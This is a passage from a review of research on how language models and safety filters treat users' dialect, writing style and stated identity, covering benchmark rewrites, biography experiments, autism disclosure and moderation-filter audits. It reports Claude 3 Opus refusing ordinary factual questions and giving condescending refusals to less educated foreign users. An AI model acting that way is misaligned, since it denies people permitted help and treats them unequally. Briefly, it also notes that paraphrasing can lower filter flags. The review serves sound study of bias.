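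#### Bad styles and transferable attacks

An attack transfers when an input found by attacking one model also makes another fail. A style that several models handle badly doesn't by itself show transfer, because the correlations between models are based on averages over hundreds of rewritten texts. Two models could do equally badly on a persona while failing on different questions.

The evidence on whether attacks transfer is mixed. The sentences that Tan and colleagues aimed at an older model hardly transferred to BERT, while many of the instructions that Jones and colleagues found also worked on other agents. Results on personas are also mixed, with models agreeing strongly on one task and almost not at all on another. These results give some support to the idea of shared weak regions, but they do not show that attackers and ordinary users end up in the same ones. Showing that would require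 testing the same models on both kinds of input and checking whether the failures coincide.

A style that lowers many models' scores might leave their ranking unchanged. Most of the ten models in the experiment moved by only one or two places. Truong and colleagues also simulated the public DS-1000 leaderboard, where scores are closer together, and found that a model could rise 14 places or fall 19 depending on the personas. They held the other models' scores fixed, so the real shifts would be smaller if a style hurts all models.

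### Five dialects and a suspicious result

Dialect gives the clearest example of how such an experiment can go wrong. *EnDive* (Gupta, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to rewrite 12 benchmarks into African American, Chicano, Indian, Jamaican and colloquial Singaporean English. It tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek-v3 and Llama-3-8B, all from 2024 and since superseded. Each model answered once with a plain instruction and once with an added instruction to think step by step.

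Three of the tasks were FOLIO, which asks whether a conclusion follows logically from a set of statements, and GSM8K and SVAMP, which contain arithmetic word problems. GPT-4o-mini's scores on these three tasks for African American English were as follows.

| Task and instruction | Standard English | African American English | Style gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| FOLIO, plain | 72.5% | 60.1% | 12.4 points |
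| FOLIO, step by step | 73.2% | 59.7% | 13.5 points |
| GSM8K, plain | 88.9% | 35.5% | 53.4 points |
| GSM8K, step by step | 89.5% | 90.0% | −0.4 points |
| SVAMP, plain | 93.8% | 82.2% | 11.6 points |
| SVAMP, step by step | 94.3% | 93.6% | 0.7 points |

The gap on FOLIO is plausible. It is about the same size under both instructions and lies between 11 and 15 points in all five dialects. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-v3 also show gaps in the same direction. A gap makes sense because the answer to a logic problem can depend on a single "all" or "only", which a model might misread.

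The same feature makes FOLIO easy to damage in rewriting. In one rewrite, girls who attend festivals "frequently" became girls who go "all the time", and "big fans of" pop bands became "real into" them. If a later statement still used "big fans", the chain of reasoning would be looser than in the original. Native speakers rated a random sample of 120 rewrites for faithfulness, and the average score was above 6 out of 7 in every dialect. These scores suggest that the rewrites were generally good, but a high average can hide occasional changes to the logic, such as a dropped "only".

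The 53-point gap on GSM8K is probably an artefact, meaning a result produced by the procedure instead of the thing under study. If GPT-4o-mini had failed to understand the dialect, an instruction to think step by step would hardly have lifted it from 36% to 90%. The scores in the other four dialects were also nearly identical, between 33% and 35%, although Jamaican English in these rewrites is much further from the standard than Indian English is. ("If Nancy nuh likkle pickney" means "If Nancy is not a toddler".)

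A model does badly at arithmetic with several steps when it must answer without writing out its working. The pattern would make sense if GPT-4o-mini answered the dialect problems immediately but wrote out its working for the standard ones, perhaps because of a small difference in the instructions or in how the software extracted answers. Gupta and colleagues do not report such a difference, so this is a guess, but Llama-3-8B's scores support it. Under the step-by-step instruction, Llama-3-8B solved 76% of the GSM8K problems in African American English and only 58% of the standard ones, and a dialect is unlikely to make arithmetic that much easier.

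Some of the standard-English scores are odd, which raises doubts about the gaps measured from them. DeepSeek-v3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet come from different companies, yet their standard-English scores differ by less than a tenth of a point on nine of the 12 tasks. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, DeepSeek-v3 has a standard-English score of 94.10%. No single run could have produced that figure, because solving 154 problems gives 93.90% and solving 155 gives 94.51%. It may be an average over several runs.

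To make the test harder, Gupta and colleagues removed rewrites that stayed too close to the original. This eliminated 70% of the Indian English rewrites for FOLIO and left only 26 of the 164 HumanEval problems in African American English. With 26 problems, one more wrong answer lowers the score by almost 4 points. The filter also removed different problems for each dialect, yet Llama-3-8B has the same standard-English score beside every dialect. That baseline cannot have covered exactly the same problems as each set of dialect prompts, so the comparison lost the advantage of pairing each rewrite with its original.

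Many sentences in Indian English are also good standard English. Because the filter discards them, the test measures performance on the sentences that differ most from standard English and probably exaggerates the gap that an ordinary speaker would encounter.

Dialect passages written by a model need checking, because the model may not be able to write the dialect a tester names. In *Meenz bleibt Meenz, but Large Language Models Do Not Speak Its Dialect*, Bui, Mager and colleagues (2026) gave open models definitions of words in the dialect of Mainz, a German city, and asked for the words. The best model gave the right word 1.5% of the time. Models should do much better with African American English, because they have seen far more of it.

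### Added conversation and hedged requests

A tester can avoid damaging the question by changing only what comes before it. *StabilityBench* (Kondrup, Yang and colleagues, 2026) did this with newer models from the GPT-5, Gemini 2.5, Gemini 3 and Mistral 3 families. A program generated earlier turns of conversation from a user with a given first language, level of education, health insurance status and assertive or tentative manner. The last turn was always the original benchmark question, word for word. This part of the study used HealthBench, a set of health questions, and StrongReject, a set of harmful requests that a model should refuse.

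Besides the flip rate, the researchers reported a degradation rate, the share of initially correct answers that became wrong after the added conversation. For answers scored on a scale, a change of more than 0.3 counted as a flip. Degradation rates reached 12.5% on StrongReject and more than 17% on HealthBench, and flip rates were higher.

A degradation rate is easy to misread because it can never be negative. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of answering any question correctly on each try, whatever the wording. Of the questions it gets right the first time, it will get 20% wrong the second time. The degradation rate is then 20% and the flip rate 32%, although style has no effect and the average score stays at 80%. Real models are more consistent than this, but their answers still vary between runs. Interpreting a rate of 17% therefore requires knowing how often the answers change when the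 model receives an identical prompt twice.

The added conversation also changes several things at once. The first turn states the user's language and insurance status, while education and manner affect the wording of every turn. A longer conversation may itself distract a model, and Kondrup and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate this effect from that of the user's traits. A conversation of the same length with a neutral user would help separate the two.

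The researchers' check that rewording had preserved the meaning passed every HealthBench question but only 35% of those from StrongReject. They attribute the low StrongReject rate partly to the checking model, GPT-4o-mini, refusing to process harmful material. The HealthBench results are therefore more reliable. They show that recent commercial models' answers still depend on more than the question, but they don't show how much of the change is due to communication style.

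A narrower change is to add a few hedging words. Dobson (2026), in *When 'I think' costs you*, reports on research at Johns Hopkins University led by Katherine Van Koevering. Her team took requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters and added features that linguists associate with women's speech in American English: hedges such as "maybe" and "I think", collective phrases such as "our team", and adjectives such as "lovely". GPT-4, Llama, Gemma and Mistral responded with less formal and less sophisticated text. They wrote longer, more complex and more formal drafts when the requests used language associated with men.

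Changing the name in the prompt from a typically male one to a typically female one had virtually no effect. The models apparently reacted to the wording itself, so a man who writes "I think" would get the same treatment. This fits the mirroring that Zhou and colleagues found, and it raises the same question of what counts as a good answer. When someone makes a friendly request for a note to colleagues, a friendly note may be better than a longer, more formal one. In a job application, the informal version could lose the applicant an interview. Measures of length and formality do not distinguish these cases. The test also combined three kinds of wording, so it is unclear whether "I think" alone would have made a difference.

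### From reworded prompts to real users

If rewording preserves a request's meaning and the baseline is sound, a style gap shows that the form of the message caused the answers to change. Researchers can seldom establish this from records of real conversations.

These experiments measure how much a style lowers accuracy, but finding out how often people use that style requires observing real users. If a style lowers accuracy by 5 points and accounts for 2% of messages, it lowers the average over all messages by 0.1 points, which most benchmarks would miss. Accuracy is still 5 points lower for someone who always writes that way.

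The 5 may be wrong for them too. A model told to write like a teenager or a learner of English produces its own idea of how such a person writes. The test will overstate the harm if the model exaggerates the style, as a filter for strongly marked dialect does deliberately, and it may miss failures if the model leaves out habits that real writers have. The experiment can't show which error is larger. Truong and colleagues recommend using text written by people wherever possible and present their personas as a cheaper first step.

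Real users also make their own requests. The CoQA passage in which the names disappeared is a story about a heart patient whose neighbour brings her soup. Rewriting it in the voice of someone who left school early does not turn it into a question that such a person would ask a chatbot. One remedy is to start with a message that somebody really sent and rewrite it in standard English. Only the standard version could then be artificial, and models imitate standard English much more reliably than unusual writing.

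## Experiments that change who the user appears to be

A model that answers "frige died last nite" badly may have misread the message, or it may have read it correctly but answered differently because of who seemed to be writing. Researchers can separate these explanations by keeping the question the same and changing only what they tell the model about the user, as Haq and Saldías did with their "Black" and "White" biographies.

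When only the user's stated identity changes, the question is equally easy to read every time, so a consistent difference between the answers must be a reaction to that identity. The fairest comparison is between two biographies of similar length and style, because comparing answers with and without a biography also measures the effect of putting any extra text before a question.

In a second design, the model judges a writer from dialect alone. This changes the wording as well as who the writer appears to be, so it is harder to separate trouble reading the dialect from assumptions about the writer. Trouble with reading should mostly make the model's judgements erratic, whereas an association between a dialect and a type of person should push them in one direction.

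### Biographies before exam questions

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2026), Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara of MIT put short first-person biographies before multiple-choice questions. They used 1,000 science questions from the SciQ dataset and 817 questions from TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. They presented the work at the AAAI conference in January 2026, but the models they tested were versions of GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3-8B from the first half of 2024.

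On TruthfulQA, all three models were significantly less accurate for users with little education and for non-native speakers than with no biography. Results on SciQ were more mixed, and GPT-4's small drop was not significant. The university's own summary, MIT News' *Study*, overstated this by reporting significant drops for all three models on both datasets.

The main experiment did not fully separate identity from style. In one biography, Alexei, from a Russian village, writes, "I speak English but not fancy, yes?" The exam question stayed the same, but the model had just read a paragraph of non-standard English. Poole-Dayan and colleagues therefore ran a further test with pairs of biographies that used very similar language, listed the same hobbies and differed only in education. The percentages of SciQ questions answered correctly were as follows.

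| Model | No biography | US, educated | Iran, educated | US, less educated | Iran, less educated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 96.2 | 95.4 | 96.0 | 96.2 | 95.4 |
| Llama 3-8B | 88.7 | 67.4 | 77.0 | 74.3 | 66.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 95.6 | 94.1 | 94.8 | 91.7 | 69.3 |

GPT-4's accuracy hardly changed with the biographies. Llama 3-8B was less accurate with every biography than without one, and it did almost as badly for the educated American as for the less educated Iranian, so most of its drop probably came from the presence of a biography. Only Claude 3 Opus clearly reacted to the user's identity. Its accuracy was 25 points lower for the less educated Iranian than for the educated one, while the same gap between the two Americans was only 2 points.

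The size of that gap is uncertain because the experiment used only one biography for each type of user. In another experiment, Claude 3 Opus scored about 80% on SciQ with biographies of two other less educated Iranians, a man and a woman. Running 1,000 questions four times precisely measures how a model responds to one biography, but measuring how it responds to a group requires many biographies.

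### Refusals and condescension

Accuracy here is the share of all questions answered correctly, so a refusal lowers it as much as a wrong answer does. Claude 3 Opus refused 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% of questions that came with no biography. It refused only 3.0% for less educated Americans and 3.8% for educated foreigners, so the combination of the two traits raised the rate. GPT-4 refused almost no questions from any group, and Llama 3-8B refused less than 2%.

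Some of these refusals concerned ordinary facts. When asked on what day of the cycle ovulation usually occurs, Claude 3 Opus called this a personal medical matter and suggested talking about fishing or old cars, although it gave other users the correct answer.

The study's most quoted figure, 43.7%, is easy to misread because it is a share of refusals, not of all replies. The researchers marked refusals that used condescending, patronising or mocking language. These made up 43.7% of Claude 3 Opus's refusals to less educated users and under 1% of its refusals to highly educated ones. The model refused between 3% and 11% of less educated users' questions, so roughly 1% to 5% of its replies to them were condescending refusals.

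In some of the examples in Poole-Dayan and colleagues' extended version of the paper, Claude 3 Opus talks down to the user, while in others it seems to speak as the user. One reply opens with a stage direction about speaking "in simple, broken English" and goes on to describe what people do "in my village". Another refers to "us country folk". The prompt was a biography followed by a question, with nothing to show that the biography described the person asking. The model may sometimes have taken the biography as a part to play, and a character with little schooling would naturally get science questions wrong. A user would still find such a reply insulting, but labelling the biography as information about the user might fix the problem.

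Role-play cannot explain the replies that address Alexei and tell him that a subject is outside his experience. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that preference training may be responsible, either because raters who know little about a topic reward answers that confirm what they already believe, or because training discourages answers that might mislead. They did not test either explanation.

Nobody appears to have repeated the biography test on current models. The closest evidence on refusals is from *HealMed* (2026), which asked models open-ended medical questions in nine languages. GPT-5.4 explicitly refused 0.06% of them and Gemini-3-Flash refused none, while the older GPT-4o refused 2% of those in Zulu. The questions came without biographies, so these low rates do not rule out that models react to a user's identity. Wording alone also still causes failures. In *Individual and Combined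 Effects of English as a Second Language and Typos* (2026), ChatGPT-5.2 scored 86% on a general knowledge test in standard English and 69% when the questions imitated the English of Arabic speakers.

### Telling a model that you are autistic

In *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026) tested whether chatbots' advice changes when the user mentions being autistic. They wrote scenarios based on 12 stereotypes of autistic people, and each scenario ends in a choice between two actions. In one, a tired user asks whether to join colleagues for drinks or decline.

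Six models then produced 20 variations of each scenario, giving 120 per stereotype. The same models (Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Llama 4 Scout, Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V3, all since superseded) gave advice under four conditions: the user claimed the stereotypical trait, claimed its opposite, said "I am autistic" or an equivalent, or disclosed nothing. Ten runs per scenario and condition produced about 345,000 responses in total.

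The researchers used the first two conditions to check that the scenarios measured what they intended. If "I am introverted" did not make a model more likely to recommend staying at home, the scenario would be a poor test of that stereotype. Mentioning the traits changed the advice significantly in 64 of the 72 combinations of model and stereotype, and disclosing autism did so in 36.

Disclosing autism had the largest effect on advice about invitations. Claude 3.5 Haiku advised declining them in 74% of responses when the user disclosed autism and in 16% when the user did not. Across the six models, disclosure made this advice about 2.4 times as likely. Most models also became more likely to recommend avoiding dates, confrontations and unfamiliar choices.

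Wohn and colleagues summarise such shifts as a relative gap:

gap = |p₁ − p₂| ÷ the larger of p₁ and p₂

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of responses recommending one of the two options, with and without disclosure. The gap for Claude 3.5 Haiku on invitations is 0.79. When one option is rare, the raw percentages are a better guide, because the size of the gap depends heavily on which option is counted. If recommendations of the rare option rise from 5% to 10%, the gap is 0.5, but the same change gives a gap of about 0.05 when counted by the other option, which falls from 95% to 90%.

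The data only partly support the idea that the models treated "autistic" as another word for "introverted" or "uninterested in romance". If they had, the scenarios in which a trait changed the advice most should also have been those in which autism did. The average correlation between the two effects was between 0.01 and 0.33, depending on the model. For dating and confrontation in particular, something other than the named stereotype seems to have made the models cautious.

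One possible explanation for the shift in advice is that people seldom mention a diagnosis for no reason. A friend who heard "I'm autistic, should I go for drinks?" might assume the speaker was worried about noise or exhaustion. Adding an equally personal but irrelevant fact to the same question would show how much of the shift is specific to autism.

The experiment cannot show whether the cautious advice was worse, because nobody can say whether a tired stranger should go for drinks. The researchers therefore showed examples to 11 autistic adults in the United States. An autistic member of the research team led the interviews. Some participants found the advice affirming because it took overstimulation and burnout seriously. Others called it infantilising, or worried that it would keep vulnerable people from the company they needed. One objected that it "takes a statistic and smears it across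 everybody". With only 11 participants and examples picked by the researchers, the interviews cannot show which view is more common, but they do show that autistic people can react to the same advice in opposite ways.

### Structure, tone and explicit instructions

*How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context* (Gupta and Buryi, 2026) tested two more recent models, GPT-5 (in its chat version) and Claude Sonnet 4.6. It examined whether information about the user in the system prompt changed the structure of the answers or only their tone. The study used 24 requests, four user profiles (ADHD, autism, dyslexia, and autism with ADHD) and three conditions: no system prompt, a profile alone, and a profile with instructions on how to adapt.

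On average, answers gained about 1.6 headings and 39 tokens with the profile alone, and 2.2 headings and 84 tokens with instructions. Words such as "maybe" and "perhaps" fell from about two per answer to fewer than 0.5 in both conditions, and the models became less effusive.

These changes are weak evidence that the models reacted to a diagnosis. The instructions called for headings and small steps, so a model that supplied them was following those instructions. Even the profiles included preferences about format, level of detail and tone. Stating only "I have ADHD" might have changed the answers much less. An answer with more headings is also not necessarily better in substance.

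The results on masking (hiding neurodivergent traits to pass as typical) are more informative. In some requests, the user asked how to force themselves to be more "normal". Two LLM judges scored every answer from 0 to 4 for how much it encouraged masking.

| Model | No profile | Profile alone | Profile and instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5 chat | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.50 |

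Naming the condition made almost no difference. The models seldom recommended imitating neurotypical behaviour to begin with, and their scores for this fault fell only when the system prompt told them not to recommend it. The two judges agreed so poorly on whether answers were infantilising or stereotyped that Gupta and Buryi treat those scores as exploratory. The complaint that divided Wohn and colleagues' participants therefore remains untested on these newer models.

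### Identity without an announcement

Few people introduce themselves to a chatbot with a paragraph about their schooling and hobbies. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge this and point to ChatGPT's memory feature, which stores personal details and uses them in later conversations. They also cite 2025 work by Wang, Ho and Koyejo, which found that models generally did worse when they had personal information, including when real ChatGPT users entered the test prompts themselves. But a stored note that a user lives in Iran is much less conspicuous than Alexei's biography, so it may affect the model's answers less.

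In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) used real conversations instead of a user biography. They took 8,011 conversations between 1,396 people and various chatbots, and placed each one before a fixed set of new questions about medical symptoms, legal rights, government benefits, politically charged facts and starting salaries. The questions were written so that the user's identity should not affect the answer. Since the dataset records each person's age, gender and ethnicity, the researchers could compare how Llama 3 70B and Qwen3-32B answered members of different groups.

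In some subject areas, the answers showed statistically significant differences between Black and White users, or between women and men, on more than half of the questions. With thousands of conversations, however, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant. For the medical and legal questions, the researchers also chose those on which each model was least certain, where a small influence has the most effect on the answer. Their chart of average effects by gender and ethnicity uses scales that extend only to about 0.1 in log odds (about 2.5 percentage points on an evenly balanced yes-or-no question) and a few hundred dollars of salary. Differences of this size would be hard for any one user to notice, but they could add up across millions of answers.

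The design is realistic, but it doesn't isolate the effect of identity, because the earlier conversation reflects differences in both what groups discuss and how they write. Kearney and colleagues also measured whether answers were consistent, not whether they were correct. Black users were more likely than White users to be told to seek medical attention for the same symptoms, but without a reference answer it is unclear which group got the better advice.

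### Judging a writer by dialect

In the matched-guise technique, which dates from the 1960s, listeners rate recordings of the same speaker saying the same thing in different accents, so any difference in their ratings reflects attitudes to the accent. *Could the way you write affect how AI judges you?* (Dalhousie News, 2026) describes how Chowdhury Mohammad Abdullah and Rita Orji of Dalhousie University adapted the technique for ten open-weight models. They used 260 sentences in four versions: Standard American English, African American Vernacular English, Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin. The models assessed each writer as a possible tenant, neighbour or roommate, and the researchers measured how strongly the models associated the writer with words such as "reliable" or "shady". From more than half a million scores, the researchers found that models can attach different stereotypes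 to different dialects.

The Nigerian varieties address a weakness in earlier comparisons of the two American ones. African American Vernacular English is associated with Black speakers and has low prestige, so a poor rating could reflect either. Nigerian Standard English and Nigerian Pidgin are both associated with Black speakers, but Standard English has more prestige. Prestige would be the likelier explanation if models rated only Pidgin badly, and race if they rated both badly. Nationality complicates this, since a model might react to both varieties as foreign.

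The four versions differ in origin as well as dialect, so Orji goes too far in arguing that, because they mean the same thing, any difference in the results must come from dialect alone. According to *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026), the paper behind the news report, the African American sentences were real Twitter posts, while a language model wrote the Nigerian ones. Two native speakers checked the Nigerian sentences for meaning and authenticity, but the model may still have exaggerated features of Pidgin. Casual phrasing could also count against a prospective tenant in any dialect.

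A model that judges a writer harshly does not necessarily give a user worse answers. In a preliminary test, *Do LLMs condition safety behaviour on dialect?* found that Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct's answers scored almost the same for alignment whether requests were in standard or African American English, though this was only one small model and one measure. The Dalhousie result matters most when a landlord or employer uses a model to assess what applicants have written, because the judgement is then what the model is being used for.

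### Adapting to identity and treating people unequally

Some adaptation to the user is clearly harmless. In *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023), ChatGPT was slightly more likely to supply an American word, such as "apartment" instead of "flat", when told that the person giving the definition was American. A rule that every user must get an identical answer would forbid this.

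When a question has one correct answer, such as when ovulation occurs, it is fairly easy to tell how a model may adapt its reply to the user. The answer is the same whatever the user's education, so the model can use plainer words for someone who reads with difficulty but should still give the fact. In one reply, Claude 3 Opus said it was not answering because it might mislead the user. This concern has some basis, since wrong answers do more harm to people who cannot check them. But the model gave other users correct answers to the questions it refused, so in those cases refusing did not protect anyone from a wrong answer.

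Advice is harder, because a real difference between groups can still be a poor guide to what suits the person asking. Suppose that 60% of autistic people and 40% of other people would be happier skipping the drinks. A model that always recommended what most of the user's group preferred would tell every autistic user to stay at home and everyone else to go. The groups' preferences differ by 20 percentage points, but the advice would differ by 100, and it would be wrong for 40% of each group. The model would serve both groups better by asking whether the problem is noise, tiredness or the company.

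It also matters who decides whether identity is relevant. "One user's bias could be another user's personalization," Rho, one of the researchers on the autism study, says in *Disclosing autism to AI chatbots prompts overly cautious, stereotypical advice* (Petrova, 2026). Her team proposes controls that let users set how much their identity influences the answers. Gupta and Buryi's results suggest that stating a preference outright also helps, though this puts the work on users and assumes they know what to ask for. Neither remedy helps much when the model responds to a user's dialect, which, unlike a diagnosis, the user cannot leave out of the next message.

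## Audits of refusals and safety filters

A safety filter can block a message before it reaches the language model, so the user gets no answer even if the model would have coped well with the wording. Filters are also easier to audit than a chat model's own refusals. As earlier sections described, refusals can depend on a user's biography or the grammar of a request, but an auditor usually sees only that the model refused. A filter normally gives a score as well as a decision, so the auditor can measure how much a change of wording shifts the score.

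### From a score to a decision

A typical filter learns from texts that people have labelled harmful or harmless. It scores each new message, often between 0 and 1, and flags any that exceed a threshold. *Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) gives an example involving image generators, which make pictures from written prompts. A prompt for a black and white photograph of an unmade bed scored 0.07 on NSFW-T, an open-source filter from 2022 with a threshold of 0.5. The same request in African American English, in which the bed was "all messed up", scored 0.69, so the filter flagged it.

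A threshold of 0.7 would have let both versions through, along with every harmful prompt that scored between 0.5 and 0.7. Raising a threshold reduces the false-alarm rate (the share of harmless messages that the filter flags) but increases the miss rate (the share of harmful messages that it lets through).

Researchers often compare filters by their AUC (area under the curve), which doesn't require choosing a threshold. AUC is the probability that a filter scores a randomly chosen harmful message higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Perfect ranking gives 1 and guessing gives 0.5.

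Unusual form can cause a safety filter to flag harmless messages or miss harmful ones. If swearing or a dialect's grammar was common in the training texts labelled harmful, the filter will give high scores to harmless messages that share those features. If a harmful message uses a dialect, spelling or script that was rare in those texts, its score may be too low. Moving the threshold for flagging reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so reducing both requires a filter that more reliably scores harmful messages above harmless ones.

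### Hate-speech filters since 2019

Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, trace the evidence on dialect to a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues. The study found that features of African American English were correlated with toxicity labels in widely used hate-speech datasets, and that models trained on these datasets learned the correlation. The models were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive as other tweets. Annotators were significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when they were told its likely dialect. Part of the bias was therefore in the labels, so even a filter that matched them perfectly would have been biased.

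Commercial filters are harder to examine because their training data is secret. Achara and Chhabra (2025), in *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, tested four of them: OpenAI's Moderation API, Perspective API, and services from Google Cloud and Clarifai. They compared how often each filter flagged comments labelled with different identities, such as homosexual and heterosexual. OpenAI's filter showed the largest disparities, and all four did worst on sexual orientation. The labels concern identity or political leaning, not how people write, so these results are weak evidence of how the filters treat different communication styles.

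The fairness measure mainly compares the shares of comments flagged, so a filter that flagged everything, or flagged at random, would appear fair. Google's filter was rated almost perfectly fair, but it flagged a higher proportion of comments than the other filters did.

In a second test, more relevant to style, Achara and Chhabra had GPT-3.5 Turbo paraphrase the comments and ran the filters again. OpenAI's filter then flagged only 35% of the political Reddit comments it had flagged before. Paraphrasing had made some comments harmless, but only 16 of the 100 harmful Reddit comments that the researchers checked by hand. Some of the others may have originally scored just above the filter's threshold, so almost any rewording could have brought them below it. The study used an older version of OpenAI's filter, so we can't assume the 35% figure holds for the current one.

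In eleven languages, Sabadin and colleagues tested five open systems: a list of offensive words, a toxicity classifier and three guard models (language models trained to detect harmful messages). The harmful test cases expressed hatred without slurs or swearing. The harmless ones resembled hate speech, for example by quoting an insult to condemn it. False-alarm rates reached 69%, far higher than ordinary users would experience, because the researchers chose harmless cases that were easy to mistake for hate.

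The researchers measured the systems against the accuracy of individual native speakers on the same cases. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was reliably worse than these speakers at separating harmful from harmless cases. The guard models were at some disadvantage because they were built to judge requests to chatbots.

The larger version of Qwen3Guard did better than the small one in most languages, but not all. Average AUC across nine languages rose from 0.65 in the small version to 0.81 in the 8-billion-parameter version. In Arabic it rose only from 0.55 to 0.59, and in Hindi written in the Latin alphabet it stayed at 0.54. Many people write informal Hindi this way online, so a filter can officially support a language and still fail on a form many of its speakers use.

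Romanised Hindi also shows why auditors need to measure both false alarms and missed hateful content. The small Qwen3Guard flagged 23% of the harmless Hindi cases, compared with 40% to 50% in the other languages, but it missed 72% of the hateful Hindi cases, compared with 15% in English. Its false alarm rate was lowest in Hindi because it handled romanised Hindi badly and flagged less of everything written in it.

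The review argues that false alarms and missed harm have a common cause, because filters judge a message by its surface instead of by what the message does. Its most direct evidence that one group can suffer both errors comes from PolyGuard, a guard model that flagged more harmless cases in Arabic than in any other language and missed more hate in Arabic than in any language except Hindi. The false-alarm finding is weak, because PolyGuard's false-alarm rates spanned 12.3 points across the languages, and the researchers calculated that chance alone would produce a spread of about 12.6.

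All three researchers disclose an affiliation with Tuteliq, a company that develops systems for detecting harmful behaviour, the approach they recommend. They did not test such a system, so their results show a weakness in existing filters but not that the alternative would be better.

### Three image filters and five dialects

In an audit published in August 2026, Kim and colleagues applied the paired-prompt method to filters. They began with 4,616 prompts in standard American English, 2,400 harmless and 2,216 harmful. GPT-5.4 rewrote each in African American, Chicano, colloquial Singaporean, Indian and Jamaican English, giving 23,080 variants. The researchers then ran every version through NSFW-T, LatentGuard (a 2024 filter that compares prompts with a set of harmful concepts) and OpenAI's Moderation API.

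The three filters gave different results. NSFW-T flagged 15.6% of the harmless prompts in standard English, 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English, but only 8.0% in Jamaican English. Indian English made almost no difference.

OpenAI's filter hardly ever flagged a harmless prompt in any dialect, but it missed most of the harmful ones. It flagged 30.0% of the harmful prompts in standard English, 26.9% in African American English and 25.4% in Jamaican English. In a smaller test in German, the rate fell from 31.9% for the standard language to 24.1% for Bavarian. The rate was low even in the standard language partly because more than a third of the "harmful" prompts concerned cartoon characters, logos, political figures or political metaphors, which are mostly outside the scope of a filter for violence and sexual content.

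The LatentGuard filter flagged 37.3% of the harmful prompts in standard English and 52.4% in African American English. This is unequal treatment, but a filter is supposed to flag harmful prompts, so the error is in the standard English prompts it missed, not in what Kim and colleagues call over-flagging. The filter's false alarm rate is better evidence of harm to dialect speakers. It rose from 3.8% in standard English to 8.1% in African American English.

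#### A reaction to dialect or to unfamiliar text?

A filter that has learned to associate a dialect with harm could pass a test with random noise and still penalise that dialect's speakers. Kim and colleagues compared dialect with typing errors to find out whether filters have learned such associations or react to unfamiliar text in general. An adversarial search might also expose a general weakness with unfamiliar text.

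They measured how similar each dialect prompt was to the standard original using CLIP, a model that represents texts as lists of numbers (embeddings) that can be compared. They then added random typing errors to the original, adjusting the number until the misspelled version was about as far from the original as the dialect version was. They repeated this with five sets of errors. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of change added to or subtracted from a filter's rate.

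| Dialect | NSFW-T false alarms: dialect | Typing errors | LatentGuard false alarms: dialect | Typing errors | OpenAI detection of harm: dialect | Typing errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| African American | +16.8 | 0.0 | +4.3 | +3.1 | −3.1 | −1.2 |
| Chicano | +28.2 | −0.1 | −1.0 | +3.5 | −1.9 | −0.3 |
| Singaporean | +5.7 | +0.4 | +4.8 | +3.4 | −1.5 | −0.4 |
| Indian | +0.1 | +0.1 | −2.5 | +2.5 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
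| Jamaican | −7.5 | −0.1 | +2.7 | +5.2 | −4.6 | −2.8 |

Two dialects greatly increased false alarms from the NSFW-T filter, while typing errors barely affected them. A prompt about a boy on a skateboard scored 0.05 in standard English, 0.04 with typing errors and 0.92 in African American English. Tests that used only misspellings would have missed this problem.

The results for the other two filters do not fit the researchers' conclusion that the penalty comes from dialect and not from unfamiliar text in general. Typing errors raised LatentGuard's false alarms in every comparison, and for three dialects they raised them more than the dialect did. With OpenAI's filter, typing errors caused a drop in detection over a third as large as the drop for African American English and about 60% as large as the drop for Jamaican English. Both filters therefore seem to be affected by unfamiliar text in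 general, with dialect adding to the effect in some cases.

Kim and colleagues also cite Indian English, a non-standard variety that caused little trouble, as evidence that unfamiliar grammar is not to blame. However, Indian English is a poor test of unfamiliar grammar, because by their own description it keeps the grammar of standard American English, and its harmful prompts were closer to the originals than those of any other dialect.

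The matching also has a weakness, because two texts that are equally far from the original according to CLIP may not be equally unfamiliar to NSFW-T, which is built on a different language model. In harmful prompts, typing errors can also destroy the words that a filter relies on. One prompt's NSFW-T score fell from 0.77 to 0.13 when errors turned "grotesque" into "grotgsque" and damaged a few other words.

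Even NSFW-T may have been reacting to casual writing in general rather than to dialect. The standard prompts were terse lists of photographic terms, while many of the rewrites were chatty. One Chicano English version, which described the lights of a train as "all glowing and stuff", scored 0.93, up from 0.15 for the standard prompt. Typing errors do not imitate this casual style. Rewriting the prompts in casual mainstream English would test whether the style alone raises the scores.

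No native speakers wrote or checked the rewrites. Instead, the researchers had another model translate them back into standard English, and 98.5% passed an automatic check for having the same content as the originals. This makes a change of meaning an unlikely explanation, but it does not show that anyone speaks or writes this way.

#### Effects on the pictures and a possible remedy

Some safeguards alter the picture instead of rejecting the prompt. Kim and colleagues tested two of them with Stable Diffusion 1.4, an image generator from 2022. Without any safeguard, dialect made little difference to how harmful the pictures were. PromptGuard, which adds learned safety instructions to the prompt's embedding, moved pictures noticeably away from what the user had asked for in 20% of the harmless standard prompts and 40% to 50% of the harmless dialect ones. Safe Latent Diffusion, which steers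 the picture as it forms, did this for fewer than 1% of harmless prompts, whether standard or dialect.

PromptGuard affected Indian English almost as much as the other dialects, a different pattern from that of the text filters. Kim and colleagues report the comparison with typing errors only for the text filters, so it is unclear whether PromptGuard reacts to dialect or to any unusual wording. Their measure, the fall in similarity between the picture and the standard prompt, cannot distinguish censorship from a loss of quality.

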